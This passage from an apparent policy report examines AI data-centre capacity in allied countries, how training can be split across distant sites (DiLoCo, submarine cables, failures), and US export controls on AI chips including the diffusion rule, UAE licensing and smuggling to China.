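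In Norway, the queue for grid capacity has so far been a bigger obstacle than opposition from voters. Nscale wants to build a data centre of up to 1 GW at Hemnes, in the Helgeland region, but the queue is already full, so it can get the power only if other applicants drop out (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). According to Fenstad, the company has also applied for 140 MW at another site in Narvik municipality. Together, the two requests are five times the planned capacity of its existing Narvik site. Norway has a power surplus, but companies have already asked for more grid capacity than the country can offer.

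Waiting times for a grid connection vary a lot within some countries. The wait is roughly three years in Scotland and can be five or more in the rest of Britain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also note reports that developers are leaving Germany for Belgium because the German grid is congested. A host government that wants a data centre soon should therefore direct developers to particular substations instead of advertising national averages.

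### Why Abu Dhabi moved faster than Narvik

Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway launched less than three months apart in 2025 and planned first stages of similar size. By December 2026, the UAE project in Abu Dhabi had finished buildings for 200 MW, while the Norwegian project in Narvik had contracts for 100 MW, due for completion in 2027.

The biggest difference between Abu Dhabi and Narvik was probably the customer. OpenAI was a partner in Abu Dhabi from the start but never signed in Narvik. Microsoft's existing large contract in Narvik kept the project going, and Microsoft took the additional capacity in April 2026. The $790 million of loans followed in May, and the contractor announced the larger building contracts by early September. This sequence suggests that Nscale needed the signed customer to get the loans, and the loans to build at full scale.

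The owners' finances made this worse. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $141 million, so it has to borrow against its contracts. A wealthy state backs G42 and can also give it priority for power, and G42 could start before every customer had committed. The Abu Dhabi project also needed American chip licences, but construction continued while the companies dealt with them, and the war has not stopped the first phase.

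None of Narvik's known delays came from a shortage of electricity. Nscale's plans for West Virginia and Hemnes show the effect of the grid more clearly, because the same company is behind both. In West Virginia, it expects to have chips running in late 2027, powered by its own gas plant. At Hemnes, it has a similar ambition and much cleaner power, but no date for a grid connection. The American project could still fail for lack of money, but it has a customer willing to pay $45 billion. Such a customer would be hard to find for a site with no date for getting electricity.

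### Running capacity compared with the largest American sites

The figure of 150 MW comes mainly from Nscale's filings. At the end of August, Nscale had five active sites with 55 MW and about 25,000 chips. By November it had seven sites and 50,000 chips but no longer published their total power. If the new chips each use as much power as the old ones, the seven sites have about 110 MW. Project Southgate's 43 MW brings the total to 153 MW. This total is rough and may include some Nscale sites in the United States.

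It also leaves out the hyperscalers' own data centres abroad, public supercomputers and neoclouds such as Nebius, so actual capacity in allied countries is much higher. Europe 2031 tries to count all European AI data centres of 10 MW or more and expects them to reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026, most of it in the Nordic countries. Three American sites, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, together have more than that, with about 2.8 GW of IT power.

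Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further, finding that Europe's major reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. Most of the difference between the two estimates may arise because they count only major sites, while Europe 2031 includes small ones and relies partly on announcements. Both estimates are uncertain, but by either estimate Europe's capacity is modest and spread over many places.

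How capacity is spread across sites matters more for training than the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW site as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". Glomfjord and Southgate are well below that size. Abu Dhabi will exceed 100 MW when its first phase opens, and Narvik could in 2027. Smaller sites can still contribute to reinforcement learning and research, which use a lot of inference.

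American projects run late too. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026. Its 824 MW of IT power in November 2026 implies a total of 990 to 1,150 MW, depending on the PUE, so it had only just reached 1 GW or was about to. Even with a delay of a few months, Abilene had about four times the capacity that Abu Dhabi was testing.

Allied countries have much larger plans. Announcements of a gigawatt or more in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Canada add up to about 21 GW, and Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have almost 21 GW by 2031, 37% of it in France. The European forecast assumes that most announced projects go ahead. If only a quarter of the additional capacity came into use, as Uptime Institute's predictions for large data centres imply, Europe would have about 7 GW in 2031. That would be more than three times what it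 has now, but less than a tenth of the 100 GW that American AI data centres could need in 2030.

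## Can one training run use data centres in several countries?

Data centres in several countries can share some kinds of training run. Distant sites have shared reinforcement learning and fairly small pre-training runs, but no company is publicly known to have trained a frontier model across an ocean. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data.) Sharing matters because most AI sites in allied countries are too small for the largest runs, so they can contribute to them only by working with other sites.

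A foreign site could take part in frontier training in three ways:

- It could host a whole run, with the chips exchanging updates only among themselves.
- It could share a run with sites elsewhere, so that all of them train the same model together.
- It could do supporting work for a run at home, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning, writing synthetic training data or running researchers' experiments.

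Hosting a whole run at one foreign site requires little international bandwidth. Twenty trillion tokens (word fragments) take up about 80 terabytes (TB) at four bytes each, and a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) can transfer that in under two hours. Ten petabytes of images and video would take nine days, still short for a run that lasts months. The difficulty is finding a foreign site big enough for the whole run.

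### Why distance slows training down

The simplest way to share a run is *data parallelism*, which uses the same training cycle across sites as within a cluster. Each site has an identical copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. It then calculates a *gradient*, the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The sites exchange and average their gradients, then apply the same change to their copies.

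No site can start the next step until the exchange is finished. How long the exchange takes depends on the link's delay, which grows with distance, and on its bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second.

Suppose two sites on either side of the Atlantic train a model with one trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send 2 TB, or 16 terabits, for each step, which takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second (Tb/s). If the calculations for a step take 5 seconds, the chips work for 5 of every 21 seconds and wait for the rest. The distance between the sites adds much less delay. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in optical fibre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so a 6,000 km path adds about 60 milliseconds per round trip.

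Larger batches would make exchanges between data centres less frequent. But beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, extra data in a batch barely improves the gradient, so most of the additional computing is wasted.

Delay is a more serious problem for other ways of dividing the work. Chips in the same rack often split the calculations within a single layer of the model and must combine their results before the next layer can start. In a model with 100 layers, one transatlantic round trip per layer would add 6 seconds to every pass through the model. A site in a training run that spans an ocean therefore normally needs enough chips to hold and train a complete copy of the model.

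Standard data-centre networking also works poorly over long distances. AI clusters commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write to another's memory with little work for either processor. *MatchRDMA* (2026) explains that the sender relies on acknowledgements from the receiver before it sends more data. On the transatlantic link in the example, 7.5 gigabytes would leave before the first acknowledgement came back, and a sender that can't have that much unacknowledged data has to pause. *MatchRDMA* proposes dividing the path into segments and matching the sending rates. *ScaleAcross* (2026) likewise finds that RoCEv2, a common form of RDMA, does not extend naturally to wide-area networks. These problems have plausible engineering solutions, but a developer would need to do more than connect existing clusters over a long-distance link.

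### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, found a way to avoid most of the traffic. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy for many steps before it shares anything:

1. All *M* sites start from the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site *m* takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data and arrives at its own weights, *θₘ*.
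3. The sites average how far they have moved: *Δ* = (1/*M*) × Σ(*θ* − *θₘ*).
4. They update the shared weights, in the simplest case to *θ* − *ηΔ*, where *η* sets the size of the change. All sites then continue from there.

With *η* = 1, this formula just averages the sites' weights. DiLoCo works much better with momentum, which adds part of the previous changes to each new one, so the shared model keeps moving in directions that have been consistent over several rounds.

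The table applies this to the transatlantic example. The fourth column assumes that the chips stop during each exchange. The last column gives the slowest link that could keep up if all data were sent while the chips were computing.

| Exchange | Data sent by each site | Time at 1 Tb/s | Time spent computing | Slowest workable link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 TB | 16 s | 24% | 3,200 Gb/s |
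| Every 100 steps | 2 TB | 16 s | 97% | 32 Gb/s |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits per weight | 0.5 TB | 4 s | 99% | 8 Gb/s |

Exchanging data every 100 steps makes an otherwise impractical arrangement workable, with 3% of its time lost. But the original method sends everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. This spreads out the traffic and gets close to the figures in the last column.

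### What it costs in quality

Copies of a model that train separately become different from one another, and averaging them is not equivalent to training one model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that eight workers did as well as conventional training while exchanging 500 times less data, but they tested small models.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the penalty changes with size. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, exchanging updates every 30 steps, and compared their loss (the error in predicting text they had not seen) with that of conventional training on the same amount of data:

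| Weights | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models get larger but rises with the number of copies. With two copies, it had disappeared by the time models reached 2.4 billion weights, and tests at 4 and 10 billion also favoured DiLoCo, as the fitted curves had predicted.

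Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a 1.1% higher loss matters. Judging by the gap between the models with 1.3 and 2.4 billion weights, conventional training could reach the eight-copy result with about a fifth less compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger penalty, with the move from one copy to eight equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A developer with one large site in Texas and another in Norway would probably waste very little compute, whereas combining dozens of small Nordic sites would waste a lot.

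*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, reports the most thorough test so far. A central program collects fragments from the sites and updates the shared model without waiting for every site. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data since their last update. With eight copies of the model, the method matched conventional training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. It also worked for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This result was less predictable, because each site could balance the work among the experts only locally.

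The benchmark results are noisy. After further training, a 5-billion-weight Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4 for the conventional model, but 35.4 against 23.8 in mathematics. Overall, the two methods look roughly equal, though a small loss of quality could easily go unnoticed at this scale. Expecting the same for models with trillions of weights is still an extrapolation, but the trend in Charles and colleagues' results is encouraging.

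The bandwidth saving is much clearer. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres with one-second steps, conventional training would need 198 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with four-bit updates.

Google also tested it on real links by training a 12-billion-weight model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the company's announcement (Douillard, 2026), says the connections carried only 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one place, while conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large conventional run would reserve far more bandwidth.

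### What companies do between their own sites

Large companies have mostly solved the problem with more fibre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, although the distances between them are unknown. Epoch AI describes a May 2025 test by Nvidia of training a 340-billion-weight model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. The test used a similar approach to data parallelism, so frequent exchange over a long distance is possible with a good enough link.

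Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in linking distant data centres. It has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, with dedicated fibre, and says they can work together on a single AI workload, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, a Microsoft manager described "a network of sites supporting that one job". Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Spending of that size suggests Microsoft is serious about using them together, but a published training result would be stronger evidence.

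Neoclouds are trying the same thing over shorter distances. WhiteFiber has linked two sites 83 km apart at 136 Tb/s, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a page from WEKA, one of WhiteFiber's suppliers. Chinese researchers have also demonstrated training across data centres, using Huawei chips. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) assigns different layers of the model to different sites, so each site sends intermediate results instead of gradients. Better scheduling cut the share of time that chips spent waiting for their turn by up to 79%.

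Epoch AI has worked out what a much larger network would require, using the example of a 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the sites. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. The sites use ordinary data parallelism and exchange gradients at every step, so the design does not depend on DiLoCo.

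To keep the slowdown to 5%, or at most five extra days on a 100-day run, each exchange has to finish within about a quarter of a second. Delay around the ring uses only 24 milliseconds of that. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires a 6,000 Tb/s link between neighbouring sites. That is an enormous amount of bandwidth, but Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, excluding chips.

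The result weakens one argument for building abroad, because a company that can combine many medium-sized sites can look for spare power all over the United States before it has to look in Norway or the UAE. Fibre on land is also easier to lay and repair than a new submarine cable, although a route through several states needs many permits.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power. Splitting a run adds points of failure and complicates scheduling and saving progress. A single campus is also safer in case future training methods need more communication. On this view, developers would split runs mainly at around 10 GW and above, in blocks of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centres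 across regions, partly because of power and cooling limits, so developers may start splitting runs sooner.

### Generating attempts abroad

Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide between countries. Many sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks at the same time, because this is inference and doesn't require the sites to exchange anything with each other. One site then updates the weights and sends out the new version.

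The traffic is modest. One million attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 gigabytes, which takes half a minute to send at 10 Gb/s. Sending a new version of a trillion-weight model over the same link takes about 27 minutes at two bytes per weight. In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, the foreign site keeps generating attempts during the transfer with an older version, often two to five updates behind. The model learns less from attempts that are too outdated, so a developer would probably want a faster link for frequent updates.

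Epoch AI describes how the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, by coordinating more than 800 machines over the internet. Generating attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as updating the weights, partly because the system discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, since the model learns from differences in score. At that ratio, 80% of the compute for a reinforcement-learning run could be abroad while the updating stayed at home. The ratio for frontier models may be quite different, but long tasks with many attempts should also shift compute towards generation.

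Generating synthetic data and running research experiments need even less communication between data centres, because the developer sends the model once and gets back text or results. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) already treats training as a collection of jobs, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and says the network between Fairwater sites lets the company allocate them dynamically.

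Generating attempts for a model being trained elsewhere looks like the best use for an allied site of 50 to 200 MW. Narvik could not train a frontier model alone, but it could generate attempts for one in Wisconsin without matching Wisconsin's chips or synchronising with them. It would still need a complete copy of the current model, so its security would be almost as important as the main site's.

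### What has crossed an ocean

The largest known pre-training run over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as globally distributed. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants did, though no more than 20 contributed to any one update.

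Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then shared their updates. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and added what they left out to the next update. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Each exchange took about 70 seconds on connections no faster than good home broadband, so the chips computed 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, the figure was 82%, even though the model had only 10 billion weights.

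Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in one place on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, including one of common sense, where it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2's 84.3%. The models had different training data, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the training method alone. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs of this size over the internet use about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025.

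The run was also easier than a frontier run in one respect, because each participant had so few chips that a step took 40 seconds, which left a lot of time between exchanges. A large data centre completes steps much faster, so it has to exchange more often or let the copies of the model drift for more steps.

The published evidence therefore covers small-scale training runs across oceans and runs with larger models over land. No one has publicly reported a run that combines the two, with hundreds of megawatts on each side of the Atlantic. No physical limit rules it out, and companies may have tried it privately, since they rarely publish how they train their best models.

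### Cables and repairs

MAREA, a submarine cable between Virginia and Spain, can carry 200 Tb/s, according to Epoch AI. That is a thirtieth of what each link in the 10 GW design would need. Even if the run had the whole cable, each exchange for the 72-trillion-weight model would take almost 6 seconds, which is longer than the calculations between exchanges. Exchanging only once every 100 steps would reduce the time lost to about 1%.

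Conventional training is barely possible for the trillion-weight model, since keeping the slowdown to 5% would take roughly 84 Tb/s, or two-fifths of MAREA's capacity. With DiLoCo, the same model would need only 32 Gb/s, less than a five-thousandth of MAREA's capacity, and a developer could rent that much on an existing cable. Companies have put into use only about half the capacity of existing submarine cables, according to Qu and colleagues. The spare capacity may not be on the right route, though, and northern Norway also needs enough fibre on land to reach a cable station.

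Sending data uses electricity too. Qu and colleagues assume 0.06 kWh per gigabyte, so a 2 TB transfer uses 120 kWh. If a site sent that much at every 5-second training step, the transfers would draw an average of 86 MW. Sending it once every 100 steps would reduce the average to less than 1 MW. A dedicated fibre link probably uses less energy per gigabyte than Qu and colleagues assume, but communicating less often saves energy as well as time.

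Cables also break, mostly because of fishing gear and ships' anchors. A repair ship has to sail to the fault, lift the cable and splice in a new piece, which usually takes days or weeks. The C-Lion1 cable between Finland and Germany broke in November 2024 and was working again about ten days later. At 5 seconds per step, each site would take more than 170,000 steps in that time without exchanging updates, whereas the main DiLoCo experiment in 2023 had 500 steps between exchanges. One site would have to carry on alone while the other did other work.

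The best protection against a cable failure is capacity on a second cable that takes a different route. This backup capacity is affordable at 32 Gb/s but not at 84 Tb/s, so low-communication training has a benefit across an ocean beyond its effect on speed. Reinforcement learning also tolerates outages fairly well, because a site that is cut off can serve customers or run experiments with the model it already has.

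### Failures, mixed chips and spare parts

Large clusters fail often. If each chip causes one interruption a year, a site with 100,000 chips is interrupted about every five minutes. In conventional training, a single failure can stop every site that shares the run. Decoupled DiLoCo confines the failure to one site. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips at that failure rate and found that eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop faulty machines and continue. The failure rate was arbitrary and deliberately harsh, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, so the comparison matters more than the exact percentages.

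Saving progress is harder when sites run at different speeds. If each site saved its copy on its own schedule, the saved versions might be inconsistent with each other. Decoupled DiLoCo solves this by sending a marker along with its normal messages. Each site saves its state when the marker arrives, and the central program also records any updates still in transit. A site that was offline gets a recent copy from another site instead.

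A site joining the run needs a copy of the weights and two further numbers for each weight, which comes to at least 6 TB for a trillion-weight model. Sending that takes 8 minutes at 100 Gb/s but 2 hours and 40 minutes at 5 Gb/s. The other sites can keep training during the transfer, but if it takes too long, the joining site's copy will be out of date when it arrives. A link fast enough for normal updates may therefore be too slow for a site to recover properly.

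Sites in different countries will rarely have identical chips, because they open at different times. Google tested a mix of two generations of its TPU chips, in which the slowest group ran 18% slower than the fastest, and then added further variation in speed. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the central program accepted updates immediately, the chips never waited, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for slower groups kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0. An older site abroad could therefore add to a run on newer American chips without slowing it down, at least for the 2-billion-weight model in the test.

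Sites can also join for part of a run. Google simulated a daily cycle in which extra chips were available only some of the time. Doubling the number of groups during those periods cut training time by 25%, whereas conventional training gained nothing because of the time it spent adding them. A Nordic site could train when wind and hydropower are plentiful and stop on cold evenings, although its owner would still be paying for expensive, idle chips.

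Software can work around a broken machine, but each remote site still needs its own technicians to repair it. The site also needs a stock of spare chips, cables, pumps and power supplies, since waiting for a delivery from another continent could leave whole racks idle. Small sites need proportionally larger stocks, because failures are less predictable when there are fewer machines. Replacement chips sent from the United States are also exports, so a site that runs out could have to wait for customs and, in some countries, for an export licence.

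## Who decides which AI chips may be shipped abroad?

The United States government decides where AI chips may be shipped, even when a chip is made in Taiwan and sent to a buyer in the Gulf without passing through the United States. As of December 2026, companies can ship any number of AI chips to Norway, Canada, Japan and most other allies without a licence, unless Chinese companies will own the chips or rent a lot of them. Licence requirements mainly affect shipments to the Gulf and South-East Asia.

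### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An *export licence* is a government's permission to ship controlled goods to a given foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI chips. Its regulations cover exports from the United States, *re-exports* from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

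Taiwanese chips fall under these regulations because of the *foreign direct product rule*. It gives BIS authority over a foreign-made product if the design relies on certain American technology or software, or if the factory relies on certain American equipment. Leading chip factories all use American machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip, including those designed by non-American companies. The version for AI chips applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its regulations in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

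If a foreign company ignores an American regulation, BIS can put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. Most makers of chips and servers could not do without that technology.

BIS measures chips by their *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category.

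### One shipment through the licence process

Suppose a server maker wants to send 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips from Taiwan to Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company.

1. **Classification.** The seller works out the chips' TPP and finds that they are in the strictest category. Saudi Arabia is in a group of countries that need a licence for it.
2. **Parties.** The seller applies to BIS and names the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user. It also has to find out where each company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, because a Chinese parent triggers a licence requirement anywhere in the world.
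3. **Review.** BIS shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. Disagreements go to a committee, then to more senior officials and in theory to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, but the clock stops while BIS waits for more information.
4. **Conditions.** The licence covers a certain quantity of chips for a certain end user. The government can add conditions, for example on physical security or on who may rent the chips.
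5. **Delivery and reporting.** The seller ships the chips, keeps records for five years and files any reports that the licence requires. Humain needs new permission if it later wants to pass the chips on or use them in a way the licence doesn't allow.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and to G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms. At about 2 kW per chip, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 MW, about a seventh of the 500 MW data centre that Humain and xAI have announced. A project of that size therefore needs several such licences or a much larger one.

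BIS has been more open about the conditions for selling somewhat older chips to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets companies apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 there. The seller must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and it can't ship more than half as many chips to China as it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely, and an American laboratory must test the chips before they're shipped to China. The volume limit is the easiest condition to enforce, because BIS can check the seller's own records. Once the chips are in China, BIS has little way to check who the buyer lets use them.

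### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a plan for the whole world in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country and then made exceptions according to how much the United States trusted the destination:

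- **Eighteen favoured countries and territories**, including Norway, Canada, Japan, France and Taiwan, could import chips freely.
- **Most other countries** could import about 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027, with more available to companies that BIS had approved. At about 1.3 kW per chip, that is around 65 MW, which is too little for frontier training.
- **Countries under an American arms embargo**, such as China, remained almost completely shut out.

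Large American cloud companies could get a general approval to build abroad, but they had to keep at least 50% of their computing power in the United States, no more than 25% outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A company with 10 GW of similar chips would have had to keep at least 5 GW at home and could have placed at most 700 MW in the UAE. It would have needed more than 14 GW in total to put 1 GW there.

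The rule also required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An exception let American and allied companies send these weights to the favoured countries without a licence.

BIS had tried a narrower approach three months earlier. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let the agency approve a trusted foreign data centre once, so that suppliers no longer needed a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. Approving each site took time, but the approach needed no national quotas.

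Nvidia and Oracle objected that the diffusion rule would drive customers towards Chinese suppliers. Many allies disliked it too. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the favoured list, which left out NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The cap would have applied to Sines, the Portuguese site where Nscale is installing chips for Microsoft, but not to a site across the border in Spain. The best argument for the rule was that it would have stopped American companies from moving most of their compute to countries with cheap power and weaker security. The rule also gave every buyer a published limit to plan around.

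The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Formal repeal took another 18 months, which caused some confusion. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the rule had moved an older licence requirement for shipping chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China into a different part of the regulations. A company could therefore argue that this requirement was no longer in force. BIS rejected that reading in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026).

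### The rules in December 2026

The current system combines a July 2026 rule for the UAE with a broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

| Destination or customer | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Norway, Canada, Japan and most other allies | No |
| UAE government, and listed American companies in the UAE | No |
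| G42 and its cloud company Core42, in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, except for American-headquartered companies |
| Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere | Yes |
| Data centres abroad that rent a lot of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | Yes |

The last two rows also apply to countries where shipments otherwise need no licence. Sellers using the American exception for the five countries from Brazil to Thailand have to report their shipments.

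The UAE has gained the most. In July BIS moved it into a group made up mainly of NATO members and other close allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI among the American companies that no longer need licences there. But everyone outside the approved categories still needs a licence for AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says that state-owned companies do not count as part of the Emirati government. MGX, the Emirati fund backing the Fouju campus in France, still needs licences in the UAE, although BIS has promised to review its applications favourably.

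According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, G42's approval lapses after 270 days unless BIS acts, and it does not override the separate rules on forbidden uses and users. An AI data centre may run for twelve years or more and replace its chips every four, so G42 is investing for much longer than its approval covers. American companies in the UAE face no such deadline, which gives them an advantage in owning chips there.

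The Bureau of Industry and Security gave foreign policy as one reason for moving the UAE to a less restricted country group. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* mentions Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. That support is weak evidence that chips in the UAE will stay out of Chinese hands. The UAE is also the only country in the group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the decision, citing reports that technology could reach China. She also says that the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of President Trump's crypto company, according to Freifeld.

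The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the licence list after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. Decisions about chips are therefore closely tied to the White House's wider foreign policy.

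The same rule abolished the licence category for model weights. An American developer can now copy a frontier model to a data centre in the UAE without the licence the diffusion rule would have required. This removes an obstacle to hosting outside the countries the diffusion rule favoured, but the government now controls the chips much more tightly than the models that run on them.

### The AI exports programme and Pax Silica

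Neither the American AI Exports Program nor Pax Silica gives any country a right to buy chips. President Trump ordered the exports programme in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign customers. The government can then provide loans, guarantees and diplomatic support for the packages it selects. The order requires federal agencies to run the programme, but companies join voluntarily and still have to follow the export rules. The programme could help a country that lacks money for a data centre more than one that lacks permission to import chips.

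In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on technology supply chains from minerals to data centres. By February 2026 its signatories included Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They agreed to cooperate on investment, depend less on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology. The declaration is a political statement with no quotas, deadlines or penalties.

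Pax Silica offers its signatories little protection from export restrictions. Singapore was one of the first to sign, and less than a year later the United States put it on the list of countries that need a licence because of the risk of smuggling. Pax Silica may still be useful as a place to negotiate. But only the export regulations and any licence a company holds have legal force, so a company planning a data centre needs to look at those.

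### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by then, but a much larger share of China's total. Nanos and colleagues' estimate of more than 1.5 GW of smuggled chips is probably higher, since it would equal about 1.1 million chips if all of them were H100s drawing 1.4 kW each.

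The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records supports the claim that chips are being smuggled through Malaysia, but it can explain only part of the total. Even if all $3.2 billion of the servers missing from Malaysia's export records held smuggled AI chips, they would amount to between 90,000 and 160,000 H100e at $20,000 to $35,000 each, or at most a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The rest must have come by other routes or without a customs declaration, unless the median is too high. Some of the mismatch in the trade records may come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries record trade.

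Smugglers usually rely on false paperwork. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Other smugglers set up a company in a third country that looks like a data-centre operator, buy servers in its name and send them on.

Officials' handling of one such suspicion is now a political issue. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

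Smuggling is a smaller problem for allied hosting than one might infer from these numbers. Smugglers want buyers nobody knows, and it would be hard to remove thousands of chips unnoticed from a 100 MW data centre that Microsoft has rented for years. The risk is greater at small resellers and new cloud companies, including those in allied countries.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

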